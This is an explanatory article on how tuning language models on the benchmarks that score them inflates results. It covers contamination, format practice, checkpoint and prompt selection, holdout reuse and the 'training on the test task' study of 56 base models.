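# Benchmark scores of models that were tuned on the benchmark

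## What does it mean to tune a model on the benchmark that scores it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the whole set and publish the share it gets right. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and general knowledge, GSM8K has grade-school math problems that take several steps, GPQA has very hard science questions, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The score is useful mainly because it should predict how well the model will do on similar work that was not used to develop it.

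A developer tunes a model on a benchmark when something about the benchmark (its questions, their format, or just the scores that earlier versions got) shapes the model that the benchmark will later score. Without such tuning, a benchmark whose questions are a random sample from a larger class works like an opinion poll. The share of right answers is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole class, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

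To avoid tuning a model on the data that scores it, machine-learning researchers divide a dataset into three splits. An algorithm uses the training split to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers improve. The developer then compares several versions of the model on the validation split and picks one. The test split is not used until the end, when it supplies the published score. This division is often less clear for language models. GPQA has no training split. The test answers for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, are hidden, so developers use its validation split both to guide development and to score the model.

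### Every stage of training offers a chance to fit

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. A shorter stage, which many developers call midtraining or annealing, then uses more carefully chosen material. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant, first by fine-tuning it on example prompts with good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The type of data changes between stages. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedias. Midtraining added instruction data, questions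 and answers from Stack Exchange and a curated mathematics set.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, documents contact with benchmarks at nearly every stage of training. The pretraining data included exercises in the style of fine-tuning data for code, mathematics and science. When NVIDIA extended the length of text the model can handle, it added a little synthetic material to help with tasks like those in RULER, a long-text benchmark. It also changed the mix of text lengths after scores on short-text benchmarks dipped. For fine-tuning, it generated conversations from instructions in the training splits of IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model obeys precise instructions, and kept only those in which every turn passed the benchmarks' own checking programs. Reinforcement learning then used 46,000 tasks with constraints from the IFBench training set.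 NVIDIA disclosed these steps, and none is improper by the field's usual standards. It reports an IFBench score of 71.5 for the finished model, against 65.0 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 51.0 for a Qwen3 model of similar size.

### The routes, from most to least direct

The most direct way to tune a model on a benchmark is to train it on the exact test items. This can happen by accident, because older datasets contain copies of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for benchmark text in the model's midtraining data. Much of the text found was in existing public collections such as Flan, whose makers built it by putting benchmark data into prompt templates. The text found included complete validation or test splits.

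A developer can also train on paraphrases or translations of test items, so that the model learns the content of a question without processing its exact words. Such semantic duplicates are hard to filter out. The usual filter looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a benchmark. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), it misses equivalents that differ by as little as a synonym. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) instead describes searching Olmo 3's training data with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

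A model can also be tuned on the benchmark's official training split, which its makers published for this use. A recent example is Soofi S, a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report that they deliberately mixed paraphrased training splits from 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages, into the annealing stage. This data came to about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of that stage's pool. The share is small, but the data came near the end of training, when memorisation is strongest according to the Olmo developers, who cite earlier work.

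Developers can also train a model on data of the same kind or format as the benchmark that contains none of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice "training on the test task", a term they use broadly for any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. The Olmo developers, for example, had a language model rewrite discussions from academic corners of Reddit as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Shared datasets spread the practice further. NVIDIA publishes a synthetic collection that includes general-knowledge questions in the style of MMLU. The Soofi developers trained on it, and *EngGPT2* (2026) records that the developers of another recent model did too. A team that trains on this collection is training for MMLU's format, even if nobody on the team had MMLU in mind.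 By the opinion-poll logic, the score is still a sound estimate for further multiple-choice questions, but it becomes weaker evidence of how well the model does other work.

Selection on the benchmark is the least direct route, because no benchmark-like text has to enter the training data. The developer tries several data mixes, settings or checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) and keeps whichever scores well. To settle the pretraining mix of Olmo 3, its developers trained a swarm of very small models, each on a different mix, and measured on a suite of benchmark tasks how improbable each model found the correct answers. For every task *t* they fitted a function *f<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) that predicts this error from the vector *w* of data shares. They then chose, within limits on how often to repeat scarce data, the *w* with the lowest average prediction:

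*w*\* = argmin<sub>*w*</sub> (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *f<sub>t</sub>*(*w*), where *T* is the number of tasks.

The benchmarks enter only through the fitted functions, but they influence the mix of trillions of training tokens. When the developers replaced the suite with one that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure returned a mix that favoured that ability. Selection can also happen at the end. NVIDIA averaged checkpoints of its largest 2026 model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), in many ways and picked the average that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code.

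### What counts as cheating

Researchers agree on the practices at the top of this list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues class training on test data, leakage and contamination as wrongful, and call training on the test set the most notorious violation. Training on paraphrased or translated test items belongs in the same group. Droste and colleagues disclosed a contamination incident and withdrew the scores when such versions of GPQA's questions got into the Soofi data by mistake.

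Training on the test task, by contrast, is acceptable or at least unavoidable, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They argue on practical grounds that a newly pretrained model has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, and that much of a developer's job is teaching it to answer them. A model that knows chemistry but has rarely seen a multiple-choice question may score badly on a chemistry test mainly because the format is unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also count choosing a data mix through trial runs on benchmarks, as was done for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, as training on the test task.

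Tuning on the official training split is also legitimate, as long as the published score comes from a different split. The Olmo developers included the training questions when they scored some benchmarks, to get a larger sample, so they had to remove those questions from the midtraining data too.

Selection, or using benchmark scores to choose between models, is the least settled case. By the textbook definition, a test split used this way becomes a validation split, and its score no longer counts as a test. Developers routinely do it anyway. The Olmo developers describe one of their mathematics datasets, carried over from OLMo 2, as made to improve general mathematical ability "measured in terms of improvements on the GSM8K test set". They also kept four benchmarks, one for each broad ability they were targeting, out of development and did not run the model on them before release, a precaution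 that many other developers do not report. This protects those four scores against selection but not against practice in the format, since one of the four, MMLU Pro, is a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU.

### How common the ordinary routes are

Droste and colleagues defend their paraphrased training splits as analogous to TinyMATH and Flan, two ingredients of Olmo 3's midtraining, and to the benchmark-seeded synthetic data of the Nemotron 3 family. The reports on those models only partly support this analogy.

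TinyMATH is fairly similar to Soofi's material, except that its problems are new rather than rewordings of existing ones. The Olmo developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and added worked solutions. Their stated purpose was to improve performance on MATH. In a short trial run on equal parts of this material and web text, the MATH score rose by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

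The analogy mostly fails for Flan because, for the benchmarks in their evaluation suite, the Olmo developers tried to remove the kind of material that the Soofi developers added. Flan makes up 5% of the midtraining mix and contains benchmark training data. But the Olmo developers first removed every match their filter found to any split of those benchmarks, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples from sources such as Flan.

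Nemotron 3 Ultra is the best match for a model tuned on the benchmark that scores it. NVIDIA used the training splits of many public datasets as seeds to generate new questions with the same structure, difficulty and answer format, and says it kept held-out test splits out of the process. In a trial run, adding this data raised GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9, MMLU-Pro from 64.8 to 66.6, the code average from 73.2 to 75.1, and mathematics only from 87.6 to 87.9. GPQA has no training split that could have served as a seed, so if NVIDIA excluded the test splits as described, the largest gain was on a benchmark that contributed nothing to the data.

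The practice is common, at least among developers who publish their recipes. Those developers are a minority. Droste and colleagues complain that most open releases document their training with little more than a token count. We don't know how often other developers do the same, and it would be unfair to hold the practice only against those who disclose it.

### Fitted, indirectly affected and untouched metrics

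Imagine a developer who trains a model on several thousand multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark's training split, then runs three tests. On that benchmark's test split the score goes from 60 to 72. On a multiple-choice history test, which the developer never considered, it goes from 55 to 59. On a test that asks for working computer programs it stays at 30. (The numbers are invented.)

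The science score is a *fitted metric* because the developer used it, directly or through its data, to train or choose the model. The history score is an *indirectly affected metric*. Nobody tuned on it, but tuning on something else changed it, perhaps by making the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. An indirectly affected metric can also fall. The programming score is an *untouched metric*, which the tuning does not measurably change.

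To test the Reddit questions, the Olmo developers continued training an unfinished model on 10 billion tokens, once on web text alone and once on web text mixed with the questions.

| Benchmark | Web text only | With Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
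| MBPP in several programming languages | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The multiple-choice scores, which the questions were meant to raise, went up. Both mathematics scores fell. One programming score rose and the other fell by about as much. With only one pair of runs, it is hard to tell whether programming was unaffected or whether there were two small, opposite effects.

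"Fitted" describes what the developer did, regardless of what happened to the score, so a fitted metric can fail to rise. The Olmo developers found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their midtraining data, yet the model did better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked copies. The likely explanation, which they take from the makers of another open model, is that those copies had a different format from the test. A metric can also become fitted during development. Once a team uses a whole table of scores like the one above to decide whether to keep a dataset, every score in the table has helped to choose the model and is to that extent fitted.

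### Two questions to keep apart

A benchmark score can be used to predict how a model will perform elsewhere or to compare it with another model. The comparison is fair if the difference in scores reflects the models and not unequal preparation. Scores can be reliable for one of these purposes but not the other. If two developers train their models equally hard on the same exercises, both scores may be far too high as predictions while the ranking remains sound. The reverse can happen when two models know the same amount, but one has practised multiple choice extensively and scores 70, while the other has had no such practice and scores 60. The 70 may accurately predict how the first model will do on the next multiple-choice exam, but the ten-point gap would mislead a buyer who wants answers in full sentences.

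Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are concerned mainly with fairness, and they experimented on 56 models to find out how much of the apparent difference between models comes from different amounts of preparation. Their evidence doesn't settle how well a benchmark score predicts performance elsewhere. Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, scores 71.5 on IFBench, but a customer who wants to know how well it will follow her business's instructions needs to see it tested on instructions unlike those in its training set. To know whether its 6.5-point lead over GPT-OSS 20B means anything, she would need to know how much practice GPT-OSS had with constraints like IFBench's, or give both models the same amount.

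## How much can fitting and selection add to a score?

When a developer tunes a model on a benchmark, the model usually scores higher there than it would on fresh questions. The expected gap is called the *optimism* of the score. A developer can cause it by fitting the model to the test data, or by testing several finished models on the same data and keeping the best. In simple examples, the optimism from each can be calculated by hand, which gives a sense of how many points fitting and selection can add.

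### Fitting a model to the data that scores it

Suppose a researcher has the sale prices of *n* houses, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*, and fits a model that returns a fitted value *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* for each house. She measures the error as the average of (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*)². Now imagine that the same houses sell again under the same conditions, with new random noise in the prices, *y<sub>i</sub>*′. To see how much worse the old fitted values will do on the new prices, expand both squares:

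(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*)² = *y<sub>i</sub>*² − 2*y<sub>i</sub>ŷ<sub>i</sub>* + *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*²

(*y<sub>i</sub>*′ − *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*)² = *y<sub>i</sub>*′² − 2*y<sub>i</sub>*′*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* + *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*²

Old and new prices have the same distribution, so on average the squared terms are equal in the two lines and only the middle terms differ. The new price is independent of the fitted value. The old price is not, because the researcher used it to compute the fitted value. The expected difference for one house is therefore twice the covariance between its price and its fitted value, and averaging over the houses gives

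optimism = (2/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Cov(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*).

The statistician Bradley Efron developed this result into a general method for estimating prediction error. The covariance measures how strongly the fitted value for a house varies with the random part of that house's price.

In ordinary linear regression with *d* parameters and noise variance *σ*², the covariances add up to *dσ*², because each parameter lets the model fit one dimension of the noise. The optimism is then 2*dσ*²/*n*, which is 2 × 10 × 1/100 = 0.2 for 10 parameters, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1. If the linear model is correct, the researcher should expect an error of 0.9 on the prices she fitted the model to and 1.1 on new ones.

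A model that memorises every price has an error of zero on the old data and 2*σ*² on the new. But if the researcher computes the fitted values without using these prices, every covariance is zero and so is the optimism, however many parameters the model has. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters can therefore get an unbiased score on a test that played no part in its development.

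The formula also holds for yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, where the squared error is the error rate. But it doesn't directly give a number for a language benchmark, because it compares old and new observations of the same cases, whereas the right answer to an exam question stays the same and "fresh data" means new questions. The same reasoning still applies, so optimism grows with how strongly the model's answers depend on the particular items used to score it. Training on test items can make that dependence very strong. Practice in the format creates much less of it, since what the model learns also helps with new questions of the same kind.

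### Keeping the best of several checkpoints

The effect of selection is easier to express in points than the effect of fitting. If a checkpoint would correctly answer 70% of all questions of the kind in a benchmark, its score on 500 of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 points, so a score of 68 or 72 would be unremarkable.

Now suppose the developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70% and an independent sampling error. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the best checkpoint should therefore score about 1.87 × 2.05 = 3.8 points too high. The developer publishes a score of about 73.8% for a model that is no better than the 19 she discarded, even though no test questions entered the training data.

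The same calculation for other cases gives the following expected excess, in points, at a true accuracy of 70%:

| Equally good, independent candidates | 231 questions | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Most of the excess score comes from the first few candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 100 adds little more than a point on a 500-question test. Using ten times as many questions cuts the excess by about two thirds.

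Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, checked this kind of arithmetic by simulation. They gave every candidate the same true accuracy of about 59.6% and scored it on 500 simulated questions. On average, the best of 3 candidates scored 1.5 points too high, the best of 20 scored 3.7 points too high and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. They also compared two equally good systems, A and B, on the same questions. When both teams tried 3 candidates, A won 48.3% of the time. When A's team tried 20 and B's still tried 3, A won 86.3% of the time, and with 50 candidates it won 94.0%, so the ranking mostly reflected which team had tried more candidates.

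Error bars don't correct this, because they are centred on the inflated score. In a related simulation with 50 equally good candidates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time and lay entirely above it the rest of the time.

Real checkpoints are rarely independent, because two copies of a model saved a few thousand steps apart answer mostly the same questions correctly. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit the model, both scores rise together. Choosing the higher score therefore adds only the luck that differs between checkpoints. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 reduces it from 3.8 points to 1.9, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.2.

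Candidates also differ in quality, so the selected model's lead is usually partly real. If one checkpoint is truly five points better than the rest, it will usually be selected, and its score will be only slightly inflated. Selection inflates the score most when the candidates are close in quality, which is also when a developer has most reason to choose between them by benchmark score.

### Going back to the same test set

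The best-of-20 calculation assumes that the developer has all 20 checkpoints before she looks at any score. In practice she looks at a score, changes something and tests again, so each new model depends on the earlier scores. Statisticians call this *adaptive* use of the data, and it can inflate the score far more than a single choice among finished checkpoints.

As an extreme example, suppose a contestant who knows nothing takes a test of 500 true-or-false questions. He submits 500 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. If he keeps the best sheet, he can expect about 57%. He can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer across all 500 sheets for each question. After the reversal, most sheets are slightly better than chance on this test, and combining them adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet should score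 about 79%, while his accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

Machine-learning competitions face a milder form of this problem. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, lets teams submit predictions repeatedly and shows their scores on a public leaderboard. It limits how often teams can submit and ranks them at the end on a separate, hidden part of the test set, which protects the final ranking but not the public one.

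Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a *reusable holdout* in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout, the data reserved for testing, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When she asks about a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, she learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, which is a sign of overfitting, she gets the holdout average with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. With these limits, she learns too little about individual test items to fit her models to them.

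The guarantee covers data drawn independently from one distribution. The number of questions the algorithm can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. An analyst can therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely if their models mostly generalise, but will reach the limit by repeatedly submitting overfitted models. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar method for a wider class of hypotheses and notes the same limit.

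In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for leaderboards. A new submission changes the displayed score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and the algorithm rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score. The random answer sheets in the example would be nearly useless under this rule, because their author could no longer see which ones scored slightly above or below 50%.

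The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, however the team chooses what to submit. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error is with high probability at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. The proof uses the fact that each improvement must exceed the margin, which limits the number of improvements, so a short message could describe everything the team has learned from the leaderboard. With so little information, the team can't have adapted much to the test set. For Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, by contrast, Blum and Hardt observe that the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

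These are worst-case bounds, and they are loose for a small benchmark. With 500 questions and 1,000 submissions, the expression in the Ladder's bound is about 0.30, or 30 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. But when Blum and Hardt ran a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly while the Ladder's bias stayed small. The two leaderboards were nearly the same on real submissions from one Kaggle competition, where there had been little overfitting to begin with. The Ladder also relies on participants not using multiple accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

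Neither method helps with most language benchmarks, because both need someone to keep the test answers secret and control what developers learn about them. Anyone can download MMLU or GSM8K with the answers, score a thousand checkpoints privately and publish only one of the scores.

### The winner's curse when developers tune prompts

The same problem arises when the model itself stays fixed. Developers often search for a prompt (the instructions and worked examples placed before each question) that makes a model score well. The best prompt's score is probably due in part to luck. Economists call this effect the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the winning bidder has probably overestimated the prize.

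Zhang and colleagues studied how developers should report such results. They searched for prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using either random search or DSPy, a software framework that improves prompts automatically. With four token limits, this made 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and limit. Each search used 100 questions and ended with a shortlist of six or ten prompts. More than a thousand other questions were available for scoring the shortlist.

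Their correction, called SIREN, first freezes the shortlist. It then randomly splits the scoring questions into two halves, weights each prompt by its score on one half, and measures the weighted average accuracy on the other. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. To get confidence intervals, it randomly reweights the questions many times and measures how much the estimate changes. Within a split, SIREN never uses the same question both to weight a prompt and to measure its accuracy, which removes the direct source of upward bias.

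The authors compared SIREN with three more familiar ways of reporting: the highest score on all the questions, the score that the winner on one half gets on the other half, and the average of that second-half score over ten splits. They checked whether each method gave the right sign for the difference between the tuned prompts and the model's default prompt, which shows whether tuning helped or hurt. The results depend heavily on what is taken as the true difference.

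| Way of reporting | Wrong sign out of 176, against SIREN's weighted rule | Wrong sign out of 176, against the method's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on all questions | 67 | 11 |
| Winner of one half, scored on the other | 55 | 50 |
| The same, averaged over ten divisions | 41 | 28 |
| SIREN | 9 | 11 |

By the first standard, reporting the highest score gets the sign wrong in 38% of cases. But that standard assumes a developer who spreads her choice over the whole shortlist, as SIREN does. With the settings in the main experiments, a prompt that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, so SIREN's rule is close to picking a prompt at random. A developer who always deploys the top-scoring prompt doesn't choose this way, and some of her apparent advantage is real.

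One of the models, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt, 21.4% with the best prompt from one DSPy search, and 19.3% under the weighted rule. Reporting the best prompt's score makes tuning look helpful, while reporting the weighted score makes it look slightly harmful, but the two scores describe different ways of using the shortlist.

The second standard compares each method with the result of its own rule for choosing a prompt. By this standard, the highest score does as well as SIREN, with 11 wrong signs each. But the check is too lenient on the highest score, because the authors simulated fresh data by redrawing questions from the table of scores they already had. A prompt that scored well by luck on those questions keeps that advantage in the redraws, so the check can't measure how far its score would fall on questions from outside the table. The experiment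 is good evidence that the choice of reporting rule can reverse a conclusion about tuning. The simulations with a known true accuracy are better evidence of the size of the optimism.

### A checkpoint chosen on 231 public questions

Developers seldom document how they chose a final checkpoint, but there is a recent example involving JevBench, a benchmark for models that pick from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Its maintainer publishes 231 items, of which 111 form a hard tier, and keeps the rest sealed. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, trained models for this task at PayPal with data and a recipe from the open project Eikos. They note that the Eikos author's submission to JevBench disclosed that the 231 public items had served as one of the project's development sets and helped to choose its final checkpoint, though the author never trained on them.

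This is a pure case of selection on the benchmark. If the author had chosen among five equally good and independent checkpoints, the score on 231 items would be about 3.5 points too high. Weng and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints the author compared, and checkpoints from one training run would be correlated, so the real inflation could be much smaller. The selection also reached the PayPal team's models, which inherited a recipe from a project that had monitored its results on these items. The team therefore describes its own exposure as indirect.

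The PayPal team's results also show how much picking a lucky run can raise a score on such a small test. The team trained several versions of a model with 2 billion parameters, varying the data, the loss or the readout (the part that turns the model's internal state into an answer). Five of them scored 61.3, 63.1, 66.7, 67.6 and 73.0 on the hard tier. Jev, the commercial system that made this type of model popular, also scores 73.0 there, so a team that published only its best run could have claimed to match Jev with a very small model. Some of the spread may reflect real improvements, since the versions differed in more than their random starting point, but the team treats differences below about ten points between models of this size as unresolved. It released the version that scored 61.3, which it had trained before it first downloaded the benchmark.

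The team had two versions of its largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, and knew both public scores before choosing which to report. It reported the version that followed the Eikos recipe exactly, which scored 79.3, rather than the one that scored 80.2. It still calls the reported score optimistic because it could see the public items while developing the model. The same paper reports that systems score far lower on the sealed half of JevBench. Optimistic public scores would produce such a drop, but the sealed half also contains a type of item that the public half lacks, so the drop can't be attributed to selection alone.

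### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers tuned their image classifiers against the same 50,000 test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed largely the same.

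Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores fell probably because the new images were a little harder, and that repeated use of the test set had done little harm. If years of selection had inflated the old scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest record of earlier results to learn from. Instead, each point gained on the old images went with slightly more than a point gained on the new ones, so developers who chose a classifier by its ImageNet score had generally chosen well.

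Part of the reason is the size of the test set. With 50,000 images, the best of 20 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 70%, would score only about 0.4 points too high. Many language benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so selecting the best model on one of them can inflate its score by about ten times as much.

The training data also differed. Most of the classifiers in the study were trained on the same ImageNet images, which were separate from the test images, so the test set could influence them only through the decisions of people who had seen earlier scores. A language model's training data can also contain test questions or close imitations of them. The ImageNet result is therefore evidence about selection, and it can't rule out that fitting inflates scores.

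The stable ranking also depended on fairly equal preparation. When every competitor has studied the same material, a harder exam lowers all the marks and leaves the order roughly intact. Language models arrive with different amounts of leaked text and practice, so moving to new questions could cost one model ten points and another none. (Common fine-tuning, which gives every model the same task training before the test, is an attempt to restore the equality that ImageNet had by default.)

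Recht and colleagues built their new test to resemble the old one, which is the right way to look for overfitting to particular images. The same approach applied to MMLU would miss any advantage from practice with multiple-choice questions, because the new test would use that format too.

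## Can benchmark tuning change which model or method looks better?

Unlike the ImageNet classifiers, language models differ in how much they have been trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests, so a new model that beats an old one may be better or may only have had more of this training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" and tried to separate these two explanations in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They compared 56 base models that date from 2021 to mid-2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages that produce a chat assistant.

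### Newer models score higher for the same compute

A large model trained on a lot of text will usually beat a small one, regardless of which tasks either was tuned on. To allow for this, the authors estimated each model's pretraining computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a standard approximation. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

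They then divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time begin to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, for example, put instruction data into pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. To measure the difference between the two groups, the authors fitted this equation:

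*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c<sub>e</sub>*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* its pretraining compute, *r* the score from random guessing and *ε* random error. Extra compute has no effect until log *C* reaches the threshold *c<sub>e</sub>*, after which accuracy rises in proportion to log *C*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

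That lead was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, and both differences were statistically significant. Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

Newer models might lead because of better architectures, cleaner text, leaked test questions or training on the type of task being tested. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the authors couldn't directly check which of these were responsible. Retraining all 56 models on the same data would have cost far too much.

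### Giving every model the same practice

The authors gave all the models more benchmark tuning. If the newer models led only because of earlier tuning, enough extra tuning for every model should remove their lead. Otherwise, the lead should remain.

For MMLU, the practice material was the benchmark's auxiliary training set, which contains about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, the authors combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which together have about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). They fine-tuned every model for three epochs (passes through the data), then ran the benchmarks again in the usual way.

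The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Some had scored no better than random guessing on a benchmark and gained more than ten points. After all the models had received the same fine-tuning, the newer ones no longer had a significant lead on either benchmark, and on MMLU the older ones led by an estimated half a point.

The fine-tuning might have harmed the newer models, which would also close the gap. Accuracy did at first fall after fine-tuning for the Qwen 2 models and four others, including Llama 3 8B, so the authors cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth for those that had started with the higher rate. As a further check, they tried five learning rates on the newer models and used whichever gave each model its highest MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. Choosing by test score should, if anything,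 raise the newer models' scores, but their estimated lead on MMLU only moved from −0.5 points to +0.5.

### Producing the gap on purpose

If practice explains the gap, giving practice to only some models should create one. The researchers compared the older models with copies fine-tuned on the task data for a single epoch. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the task data, the difference disappeared again.

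They also tested how closely older models resemble newer ones after tuning. Given only a model's compute and its GSM8K score, a classifier could tell older from newer models 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were tuned on 64,000 examples, the classifier was right only 52.5% of the time.

Another experiment kept the models the same and changed the test format. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) normally use a *cloze* format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists four options labelled with letters and the model picks a letter. The researchers ran ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in both formats, and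 later did the same for MMLU.

| Benchmark | Format | Lead of newer models at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, HellaSwag | Cloze (usual) | Small, not significant |
| ARC, HellaSwag | Multiple choice | Large, about as on MMLU |
| MMLU | Multiple choice (usual) | Over 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Small, not significant |

Both formats use the same questions and correct answers, so the newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. Fine-tuning every model on MMLU's auxiliary set also removed the gap on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag.

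The authors conclude that memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead on MMLU. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because memorised text may help only when the test uses the same format, as the leaked copies of GSM8K in Olmo 3's training data suggest. So leaked multiple-choice questions could in principle produce the same pattern as practice.

### Which conclusions change

Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 ranked first on MMLU and GSM8K, Meta's Llama 2 second and Pythia, a model family built for research, last. No Pythia model did better than chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families had nearly the same accuracy for a given amount of compute. Pythia's training data was a curated collection that probably contained little test-like material, while Qwen's included instruction data.

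Individual models also changed rank. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese had led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, which might have suggested that bilingual training helps. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed that lead too.

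The adjustment also makes recent progress look smaller. The authors plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, first for models from before November 2023 and then for all models. After the adjustment, the area between the two curves was about a sixth of its original size. But this comparison leaves out progress in making models cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but it costs much less to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

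Comparisons between training datasets have the same weakness. Researchers often call one dataset better than another because models trained on it score higher on benchmarks, but it may just contain more text that resembles the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that openly selects for such text. It uses embeddings to score a sample of web documents by their closeness to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier on those scores to rank the rest of the collection. Data chosen this way would have an advantage on those benchmarks over data chosen without looking at them.

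### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models. MMLU scores appear to follow this pattern, staying near the 25% expected from guessing until pretraining compute reaches about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, and then improving quickly.

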